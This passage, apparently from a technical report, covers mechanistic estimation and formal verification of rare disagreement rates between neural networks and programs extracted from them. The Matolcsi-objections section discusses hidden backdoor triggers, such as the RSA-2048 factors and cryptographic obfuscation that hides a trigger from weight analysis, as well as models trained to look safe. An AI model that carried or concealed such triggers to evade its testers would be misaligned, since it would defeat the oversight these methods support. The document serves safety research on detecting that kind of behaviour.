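Splitting would probably recover the first rate, because strings with fewer 1s have higher margins and lead to the disagreement. On the second edit, the margins would draw it towards strings with about 16 ones, past the seven that matter. A tester who tried only the first edit would conclude that splitting works at a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁸.

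Natural disagreements may be of either kind, or of a kind that nobody thought to plant. Those that remain after extraction are also the ones that the extraction method and its tests missed, while planted disagreements follow a rule that the tester could write down and whose probability they could calculate. Recovering all 20 planted sets would be evidence about natural disagreements only if those were about as easy to find as the planted ones, and the tester cannot check that without finding them.

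A method could recover every planted set and still miss most of the natural disagreement rate, and the estimator's own diagnostics don't rule this out. Importance weights can be steady even when the estimator has missed a route to disagreement, as in the earlier example with two triggers and as Yang and colleagues warn.

A method that reads activations may fail on disagreements planted by editing the program but do better on natural ones. Editing the program leaves the network unchanged, so the network's activations contain no trace of the seven strings. A natural disagreement comes from something the network computes, which the method may be able to detect. Planting the difference in the network instead, for example by training it to contradict the program on S, avoids this problem, but the extra training may leave a stronger trace than a natural disagreement would.

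## Calculating the rate from the weights

All the estimators tested so far run the network on many inputs and generalise from the results. A mechanistic estimate instead starts from a description of the input distribution, uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description, and reads the probability of the event from the description of the output. It needs no example of the event, so rarity alone is not an obstacle. Such estimates have been accurate only for networks with random weights and for a few tiny trained ones.

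### One layer by hand

Suppose a network reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which D draws independently from the standard normal distribution, and its program always gives the same answer. The hidden layer computes

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 5, so the network and program disagree when the two ReLU outputs add up to more than 5. The calculation has four steps:

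1. Pass the inputs through the weights. Weighted sums of normal variables are also normal. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
2. Apply ReLU. Each output now has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341.
3. Add them up. The margin has mean 0.798 − 5 = −4.202 and variance 0.682.
4. Take the area above zero under a normal curve with that mean and variance, which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

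The true rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than 1,000 times higher. The first three steps are exact, so all the error comes from using a normal curve in the last one. ReLU cuts off the negative side of a distribution and leaves a long tail on the positive side, which a symmetric curve misses. A first correction for this skew raises the estimate to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, still 43 times too low. The problem is smaller in wide networks, because a sum of hundreds of small independent contributions is much closer to normal than a sum of two.

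### The presumption of independence

Nobody can track every relationship between neurons in a deep network, so the calculation treats quantities as independent unless there is a specific reason to think they are linked. This default is called the presumption of independence. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe detector that responds only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate rates, whereas estimating the combined rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

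The earlier estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for a chosen SHA-256 hash relies on the same assumption, applied to the 256 output bits. A similar calculation can give a disagreement rate. If a network disagrees with its program only when the hash of the input starts with 40 zero bits, the rate is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹³, although finding one such input would take about a trillion attempts.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, illustrates the rule with prime factors. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 520 of 1,000 tested numbers score +1. A sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or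 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the untested numbers as unrelated to the tested ones and equally likely to score either way, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The true average is close to zero.

The same rule can also give very bad answers. If a function returns 1 on every input, sampling a hundred inputs would give the right average. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an expected average of zero would stay close to zero until someone explained why the function always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate is therefore not an upper confidence bound, and it can be wrong by any factor if the presumption is false.

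### Following both on the same input

For a network and program that each accept or reject,

d = P(f accepts) + P(g accepts) − 2 · P(both accept).

Estimating the first two terms separately does not help when d is small. If d is 10⁻⁸, the acceptance rates of the network and the program differ by at most 10⁻⁸, and an error of 10⁻⁴ in each estimate is 10,000 times larger. Even exact acceptance rates would not determine d. If both accept half of all inputs, d could be anything from 0, when they accept the same half, to 1, when they accept opposite halves. The calculation therefore has to follow the network and the program together on the same input.

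Suppose the network and the program each compute a score and accept when it is positive, and the two scores are jointly normal with mean zero, equal variance and correlation ρ. Then the disagreement rate is d = arccos(ρ)/π. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, ρ is below 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. It is therefore better to track the difference between the scores separately. If its standard deviation is τ times that of each score, d is about τ/π when τ is small. The same rate then corresponds to a τ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is easy to store and calculate with.

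This approach suits the programs of Huang and colleagues because pruning replaces particular signals in the network with constants. At each closed gate, the difference between network and program starts as the signal minus the constant, and an estimator could follow these differences through the later layers. This is the report's own suggestion, which Huang and colleagues did not try. The formula assumes that the difference is small and normally distributed, which fails for a rare trigger.

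### The 2024 proposal and its flaws

The Alignment Research Center proposed in 2024 to treat the network and the catastrophe detector as one long function and describe its activations layer by layer. The simplest version models each layer's activations as a normal distribution with the right means and covariances, as in the worked example. Another describes activations as sums of features that switch on independently. But features chosen to describe typical activations well might not include a "lethality" feature, which would be almost useless on ordinary inputs but informative about catastrophes. When it made the proposal, the Center had not beaten importance sampling in any of its experiments.

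The proposal also describes two fundamental flaws in this framework. One is that a layer-by-layer description does not record how the network computed each value. For example, let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and looks random. One layer computes h(x), and the next computes h(x) again and checks that the two values are equal. The check always succeeds, but an estimator that cannot capture the link between x and h(x) treats the two values as independent coin flips and gives the check a 50% chance of success.

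If a network and an extracted program both compute h correctly, the same error would give an estimated disagreement rate of 0.5 when the true rate is zero. To fix this, the Center suggests recognising that the two computations are the same and modelling h(x) as a single coin flip that both use. To do that, an estimator must model all the layers together.

The other flaw is in using probability distributions over activations. If the distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. Restricting the distribution to possible combinations avoids this, but then it cannot represent reasonable uncertainty. Suppose a function over N inputs is equally likely to return 0 everywhere or to return 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally infeasible to tell which. A sensible estimate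 of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N), but an estimate based only on possible activations has to be zero unless someone can establish that the function returns 1 on some input. The Center therefore suggested using summary statistics that need not correspond to any actual distribution.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as random sampling. The estimator receives the weights, an error tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the weights. The estimator may use as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the squared error from averaging that many runs.

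An explanation could meet this standard by just stating the answer. To prevent that, in the full version the network takes a second input, chosen at random, and the estimates must be accurate on average over that input's values. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

The argument for the conjecture is that any surprising average must come from structure, chance or both. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and returns 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If an explanation shows that the output depends only on the first ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

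An estimator that was only as accurate as sampling could not measure a rare disagreement rate. With a million runs and a true rate of 10⁻⁹, the typical sampling error is √(10⁻⁹/10⁶), or 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 30 times the rate. The Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to be far more accurate than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. The conjecture does not include this expectation, but estimating rare disagreement rates from the weights depends on it.

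The first successes were on problems without learned structure. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes one of them, which is to estimate the probability that every output of a single ReLU layer is above zero when the weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed. The method builds a polynomial approximation one output neuron at a time, and its error fell slightly faster with extra computation than sampling's did. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

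### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest results so far are for deeper networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of ReLU networks with random weights and normal inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal. The lopsidedness in the worked example is a third-order effect.

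The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. It calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes them. It approximates each ReLU with a sum of polynomials and drops the higher terms. This approximation fails for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate them separately. When they removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell as width increased.

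With both corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer. For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. They then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer against reference values from 17 billion samples:

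| Hidden layers | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

They also tested the algorithm on a rare event, in which a neuron in the fourth hidden layer received an input above 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it beat every other method tested until the probability fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

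This is the clearest evidence that a calculation from weights can measure rates too low to measure by sampling. However, the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimized them for real hardware. More importantly, training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that tracks only low orders would miss them. Programs are extracted from trained networks, so these accuracy figures for random networks don't carry over.

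In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. They used cumulant propagation to estimate the average difference between the two networks' outputs on the same input, and trained the smaller network to reduce that estimate. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. The estimate did not measure how often the networks' answers differed.

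In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the existing methods break down as depth grows. The rules allowed any method, including sampling. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in Phase 1, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in Phase 2, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Entries closed on 17 October.

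Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on the network's depth divided by its width, which was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. Write-ups from two entrants fit that conjecture but are weak evidence for it. In Phase 1, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* started with a calculation based on covariances, which did worse than plain sampling. An improved sampler scored 23 times better. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) weighted the covariance calculation by three quarters and sampling by one quarter, which reduced the baseline score by 25%.

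### Tiny trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The best-studied ones are trained to read a list of numbers and return the position of the second largest. That rule is a readable program, so each network's error rate is also the rate at which it disagrees with the program.

The Center calculated this rate from the weights for a network with ten weights and two inputs, x₀ and x₁, both standard normal. The correct answer changes at the line x₀ = x₁. The network has no constant terms, so the difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ within each of several wedges that meet at the origin. In the two wedges around the correct line, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, which turns the network's boundary away from the line by half of 1/2,048 radians. The network is wrong in the two slivers between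 them, one on each side of the origin, which together cover 1/2,048 radians of the full circle. Normal inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so

d ≈ 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate found by testing. It takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. But the method checks the wedges one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth. The larger networks were much harder:

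| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Errors on 1 input in 13,000 | Nearly exact calculation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

The Center put substantial effort into the 432-weight network. It found that several neurons store the largest number seen so far, or the largest with one position left out, but it could not explain most of the 16 neurons this way. It would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network. The network is wrong on almost 5% of inputs, so a few thousand samples are enough to measure that rate well. Estimating a one-in-a-billion disagreement rate in a trained network of this size is much harder.

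### Using the extracted program as the explanation

Hilton defines an explanation as any information that allows an estimator to calculate accurate probabilities, even if no person can read it. An extracted program is readable and explains why the network usually gives a certain answer, so it is a natural candidate for such an explanation.

How much the extracted program helps in calculating the rate depends on whether its parts correspond to parts of the network. In the programs of Huang and colleagues, each line comes from known components, and the closed gates show every signal that pruning removed. The parts of an automaton extracted by L\* have no such correspondence, because L\* uses only the network's outputs. The Center had the same problem with the 432-weight network. It built by hand a network that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but it could not match most of the trained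 network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, so it could not use the handmade network to calculate the error rate.

Even with a full correspondence between the network and the program, the disagreement rate d depends on what the program leaves out. The program can therefore be only part of the explanation an estimator needs. The estimator would also need a description of the removed signals and how they combine, which could be as long as the network's own weights.

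### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, doubts that low probabilities can be estimated well. Matolcsi asks how anyone could calculate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a particular threat. So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that there is no obvious way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. Matolcsi wrote this before the results on wide random networks, but those results don't remove the difficulty, because random networks have no learned behaviour of this kind.

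Accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even when the function is quick to compute, so probably no efficient method works for every function. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and aims for estimates that use as much information as the training process had. It illustrates the idea with logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". Each clause is true for seven of the eight settings of its three variables.

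Suppose a network contradicts its program exactly when 20 input bits satisfy 100 such clauses. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimated rate of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is the correct average over randomly chosen formulas. Twenty bits have about a million settings, so a random formula has 1.7 solutions on average, and a particular one may have none. If training selected a formula that is easy to satisfy, the estimate could be far too low. The Center answers that training must have used some information to select that formula, and a search for explanations run alongside training could use the same information.

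The Center believes this would be accurate enough to detect a model that causes harm deliberately. It is less reassuring for disagreements that pruning accidentally introduces when it simplifies a program, because training did not select them. Estimates that treat these disagreements as random might be right on average over many pairs of networks and programs but badly wrong for a particular pair.

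The plan also requires that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who now leads the Center, gives this less than a 50% chance. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The 2026 overview says that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem with this kind of structure, and calls continued failure on simple examples a potential "huge red flag".

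Matolcsi also argues that an explanation of limited size needs a way to choose which behaviour to include, and that nobody knows how to make that choice. Such an explanation could easily leave out rare disagreements. According to a later reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, the plan now uses a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, and no longer seems to need such a choice.

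Another objection is that the weights may contain no information about how properties of real prompts are correlated, since that depends on what people write. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

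The Center replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi could not say precisely what that meant even after working there for a year. The 2026 overview proposes something more concrete, learning the input distribution D from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the network. The two are treated differently because training may have shaped the network to look safe, while nothing has shaped the inputs to mislead the tester. D does not have to be estimated when it is given by a formula, as it is for the random strings that Huang and colleagues used.

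A deliberately hidden trigger is harder to handle. In Matolcsi's version of Christiano's cryptographic puzzle, discussed earlier, a model behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. To cover inputs that the testers cannot produce, Hilton suggests defining a distribution by a property of the inputs instead of a way to generate them. An estimator might then be able to work with "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" although nobody can write one down. The testers would still have to suspect that kind of trigger, and Matolcsi knows of no proposal that removes this requirement.

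A trigger can also be invisible in the weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. The Alignment Research Center concedes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against a network scrambled in this way, and plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A developer can do this, but someone who extracts a program from a finished network usually has no such record, and an attacker who plants a trigger will not supply one.

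## Upper bounds by proof

An estimate calculated from the weights can be wrong by any factor if its assumptions fail. A proof gives a guaranteed upper bound on the disagreement rate d, even if no disagreement has been found. The usual method is to divide the inputs into regions and try to prove, for each region, that the network and the program agree on every input in it. Disagreements can occur only in the regions where this proof fails, so d is at most the total probability of those regions.

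### A network with one input

Suppose D is the uniform distribution on numbers x between 0 and 1, and the program outputs "high" if x is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1.002), and outputs "high" when 3h₁ − h₂ is above zero. On these inputs 3h₁ − h₂ equals 2x − 1.002, so the network switches at 0.501. The two disagree only when x is between 0.5 and 0.501, so d is 0.001.

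A verification tool can bound d without working out this formula. It takes a region from a to b and bounds each unit separately. Since h₁ lies between a and b, and h₂ between a + 1.002 and b + 1.002,

3a − b − 1.002 ≤ 3h₁ − h₂ ≤ 3b − a − 1.002.

This technique is called interval arithmetic. On the region from 0.6 to 0.7 the lower bound is 0.098, so the network answers "high" throughout, as the program does. On the region from 0.5 to 0.6 the bounds are −0.102 and 0.298, which don't determine the network's answer. They are wider than the true range, −0.002 to 0.198, because the calculation allows h₁ to take its value from one end of the region and h₂ from the other.

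The tool then splits each undecided region into ten and tries again:

| Width of regions | Proved to agree | Proved to disagree | Undecided | Bounds on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9989 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 to 0.0011 |

This takes 70 checks in all. In the last round, some regions are small enough for a check to prove that the network outputs "low" where the program outputs "high", which also gives a lower bound on d.

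### Sampling only what the proof leaves open

A tester can stop splitting early and sample the undecided part. Call its probability ρ, and suppose the proof found agreement everywhere else. Then d equals ρ times the disagreement rate inside the undecided part. If n random inputs from that part show no disagreement, the rule of three bounds the rate inside it at 3/n, so with 95% confidence

d ≤ ρ · 3/n.

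With ρ = 10⁻³ and n = 3,000, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need three million runs for the same bound. About 3,000 of those would fall in the undecided part, and the rest would only confirm what the proof had established. If the proof also shows that the network and program disagree throughout some regions, the tester adds the probability of those regions to the bound.

This is importance sampling with D restricted to the undecided part as the proposal. Importance sampling normally gives no useful upper bound, because a tester can't know the weights of undiscovered disagreements. Here the proof establishes that every disagreement has weight ρ.

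The method requires a known D, because the tester has to calculate ρ or at least bound it. The tester must also be able to draw inputs from D inside the undecided part. When the regions are boxes and the input variables are independent, the tester can do this easily by picking a box with probability proportional to its share of D, then drawing each variable within the box's limits. Otherwise, the tester can draw from D and discard everything outside the undecided boxes. In the example, that takes about three million draws but only 3,000 runs of the network, since the tester can check whether an input lies in a box by comparing numbers, without running the network.

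The tester has to fix the boundaries of the undecided part before sampling starts. If the tester uses the samples to decide where to split next, the new regions need fresh samples. The combined result is a confidence bound rather than a certainty. A hidden trigger can't invalidate it, because any trigger that causes disagreement must lie in the undecided part, which the sampling bound covers.

### Branch and bound

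Branch and bound is the method of splitting regions until the bounds become decisive. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) use it in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* to bound the probability of any event that a formula in the network's input and output can describe. Their tool, PV, always splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability. It replaces interval arithmetic with CROWN, which bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs and preserves some of the links between units. They prove that the lower and upper bounds converge to the true probability if exact ties have probability zero.

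PV needs a formula for the probability of a box under D. Such formulas exist for independent inputs and for many distributions with dependent inputs, such as mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated normal inputs, the tester can add a linear layer at the front of the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one network, they used PV to bound how often it violates a safety rule on uniformly random inputs. The lower and upper bounds were 0 and 3.31% after ten seconds on an ordinary processor, 0 and 1.55% after a minute, and 0.08% and 0.29% after an hour. An earlier tool had taken more than 12 hours on other hardware to find the exact rate, 0.15%.

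Sampling would measure a rate of 0.15% to within about 10% in 67,000 runs, which take moments on a network this small. The hour of proof gives certainty instead of statistical confidence, but it is a slow way to measure a rate of this size. Proof is useful for rare disagreements because it leaves only a small part of the inputs to sample. After the hour, the undecided part had a probability of 0.21%. If a comparison of a network with a program reached the same point with no proved disagreements, 3,000 samples from the undecided part that also showed none would lower the bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

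Continuing the proof is usually a worse use of computation than sampling. In the example with one input, each round took only 20 new checks. With five inputs, the boundary between two answers is a four-dimensional surface, and covering it with boxes a tenth as wide takes about 10,000 times as many boxes. The ACAS Xu run did better, but its undecided part shrank only sevenfold between the first minute and the end of the hour, for 60 times the computation. Sixty times as many samples with no disagreements would tighten a sampling bound by a factor of 60.

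More input variables make the problem harder still. Boetius and colleagues used PV to determine whether a ten-neuron network that predicts income from US census data favours one sex. PV took less than 30 minutes with seven input variables but did not finish within an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. Larger networks, with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer, were hardly any harder for PV, but they predicted no better and may not have learned more complicated boundaries. A string of 150 symbols has far more variables than any of these tests.

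### Comparing two networks

PV analyses one network. A tester could compare two by running them side by side as one larger network and treating disagreement as the event, but the bounds would be poor. For example, if two identical copies of a network have scores between −1 and 1 on some region, bounding each score separately allows them to differ by up to 2, even though they never differ.

Differential verification avoids this by bounding the difference directly. If one network multiplies its activations x₁ by weights W₁ and the other multiplies x₂ by W₂, the outputs differ by

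W₁x₁ − W₂x₂ = W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂.

The difference between the networks starts at zero because both receive the same input, and it stays small as long as their weights are similar. Each ReLU needs an approximation that accounts for whether its input can change sign in either network.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool called VeryDiff on this principle and used it to compare networks with pruned versions of themselves. The largest network had three layers of 1,024 neurons and classified handwritten digits. For the digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved in 352 cases that the two networks' corresponding scores differ by at most a fixed ε throughout an input region. A leading general-purpose verifier proved this in 175 cases.

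Two networks with slightly different scores can still give different answers. If every score moves by at most ε, the top answer is certain to stay the same only where its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2ε. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried to prove directly that the two networks have the same top answer. Tracking the difference in scores made this slower, because the proof has to cover inputs on which the first network's lead is barely above zero. If the difference bound allows the lead to fall by 0.6, the second network's lead on those inputs could be negative, so the bound doesn't rule out a different top answer.

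They solve this by requiring agreement only where the first network is confident. A confidence of at least 99% means a lead of at least ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, so the two networks' outputs can differ somewhat without changing the predicted class. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, with 16 inputs and at most 160 hidden neurons, VeryDiff proved this weaker property in 77 cases, against 18 for the general-purpose verifier. On cases that both could solve, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. For some networks, though, it could prove agreement only at confidences above 99.99999%.

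If such a proof covers every input D can produce, d is at most the probability that the network's confidence falls below the threshold. Combining the proof with sampling doesn't reduce the number of network runs, however, because finding out whether an input lies in the low-confidence part requires running the network. If one input in a thousand is low-confidence, collecting 3,000 of them takes three million runs, as many as plain sampling.

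*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires a network and a compressed version of it to agree on most inputs instead of all. It certifies that their scores differ by at most ε on a share γ of the inputs around one reference input. For pruned networks, it replaces each removed neuron with a dummy neuron that outputs zero, so that the layers line up again. It then derives two linear functions of the input that bound the difference from below and above, and uses their means and variances to bound how often the difference can exceed ε. SimCert does this without sampling, so γ is a proved share of inputs and not a confidence level.

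The largest network that Li and colleagues tested had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified small colour images. They pruned 15% of it and varied 30 pixels of an image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A worst-case proof showed that the original and pruned networks' scores stayed within 0.12 of each other for changes of up to 0.37 per pixel. SimCert raised this limit to 0.44 by allowing exceptions on 0.01% (10⁻⁴) of the inputs. That rate is 100 times higher than 10⁻⁶, and it applies only to inputs around one image, not to a whole distribution.

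The probability calculation is also very conservative. In Li and colleagues' worked example, SimCert proves that the difference stays within the limit on at least 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for a calculation based on Hoeffding's inequality. Evaluating the same two linear functions exactly gives 78%. The published formula also uses the largest possible deviation of the whole weighted sum of inputs, and with that value it can't certify 99.99% unless the worst-case bound already certifies 100%. The experiments may instead have used the largest deviation due to a single input, which is valid when the inputs are independent.

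| Tool | What it analyses | Largest network tested | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV (Boetius and colleagues) | One network | 6 layers of 50 neurons, or 1 layer of 10,000 | Lower and upper bounds on the probability of an event |
| VeryDiff (Teuber and colleagues) | Two networks | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | Agreement on every input in a region |
| SimCert (Li and colleagues) | A network and its compressed version | 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | Similar scores on a share of inputs near one input |

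These proofs don't cover rounding errors unless the tool accounts for them. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding for later work, and Teuber and colleagues note that there is no principled argument that the available equivalence tools, like many general verifiers, are sound in floating-point arithmetic. The proofs therefore apply to networks computed in exact arithmetic and don't cover near-ties that rounding can reverse.

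### Putting a program on one side

None of the three groups ran its tool on an extracted program. The simplest adaptation is to split the inputs along the program's branches first and let the tool split them further. Where the program gives the same answer on a whole region, the tester only has to prove that the network gives that answer too, which a tool for a single network can do.

PV also allows the event to depend on the input through linear functions, products and operations such as taking the larger of two values. Some short programs can be written with these operations. The three-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted finds the most frequent character by adding up symbols and picking the largest total, so a tester could write "the network's answer differs from the program's" as a PV event. An automaton is harder to encode because its answer depends on a sequence of steps,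 so the tool would have to follow the automaton's state along with the network's activations.

Differential verification needs two networks. Compiling the program into a network would provide the second, but would probably help little, because the method relies on the two networks having similar weights, and a compiled program's weights need not resemble the trained network's. The pruned D-RASP programs are a better match because their parts correspond to parts of the network. A tool could treat each closed gate much as SimCert treats a missing neuron, but with a constant instead of zero. It would also have to handle attention, and Li and colleagues list transformers as future work.

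### Compact proofs

General-purpose verifiers don't use what researchers know about how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more strongly to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

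As in AlgZoo, the rule for the task can serve as the program, so a proved lower bound on accuracy gives an upper bound on d. The table shows averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Upper bound on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 39.0% |
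| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 68.4% |

The cubic proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on every sequence that mixes the same numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, but its bound on d is almost 60 times the true rate.

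Shorter proofs have to make worst-case assumptions about more parts of the network. For example, one term depends on the largest number and the last number, and another depends on the largest number and a third number. Bounding the two terms separately lets the largest number take a different value in each, the same flaw that widened the bounds in the example with one input. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%.

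Small errors with no known structure are the main obstacle. The matrix that sets the attention scores is very close to a simple one, with a main component about 620 times as strong as the next. But it is a product of several matrices, and the shortest proofs simplify each one separately instead of multiplying them out. This leaves a small error in each matrix, and a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude above the true error, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which would turn the proof into an estimate of the kind the Alignment Research Center pursues.

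The networks in these experiments had no MLPs or layer normalisation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs a promising approach, but they assessed only the idea and did not test it on larger networks.

### From two accuracies to one disagreement rate

An extracted program may make mistakes of its own. If each input has one correct answer, the network and the program can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Proofs that the network errs on at most a share a of the inputs and the program on at most a share b therefore give

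d ≤ a + b.

With a = 4.7% and b = 1%, d is at most 5.7%. The difference between the true error rates is a lower bound on d.

The upper bound is loose even when both accuracy bounds are exact, because it doesn't account for shared mistakes. If the network and the program give the same wrong answers on the same 4% of inputs, d is zero but the bound is 8%. An extracted program should reproduce the network's errors, but doing so doesn't lower the bound. The bound also can't fall below 10⁻⁶ unless both are wrong less often than that, so it can't establish such a low disagreement rate for most of the networks that researchers have decompiled.

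### What the hardness results rule out

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units and an automaton assign the same probability to every string. With unlimited numerical precision, such a network can simulate any computer program, one step per symbol, and switch on a particular unit if the program ever halts. They constructed a network whose probabilities match those of a one-state automaton until that unit switches on. An algorithm that could decide whether the two are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

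That result depends on strings of unlimited length, and it doesn't rule out bounding a disagreement rate. Any distribution over finite strings puts all but a billionth of its probability on strings up to some length. Checking those strings would determine d to within 10⁻⁹, no matter how the network behaves on longer ones.

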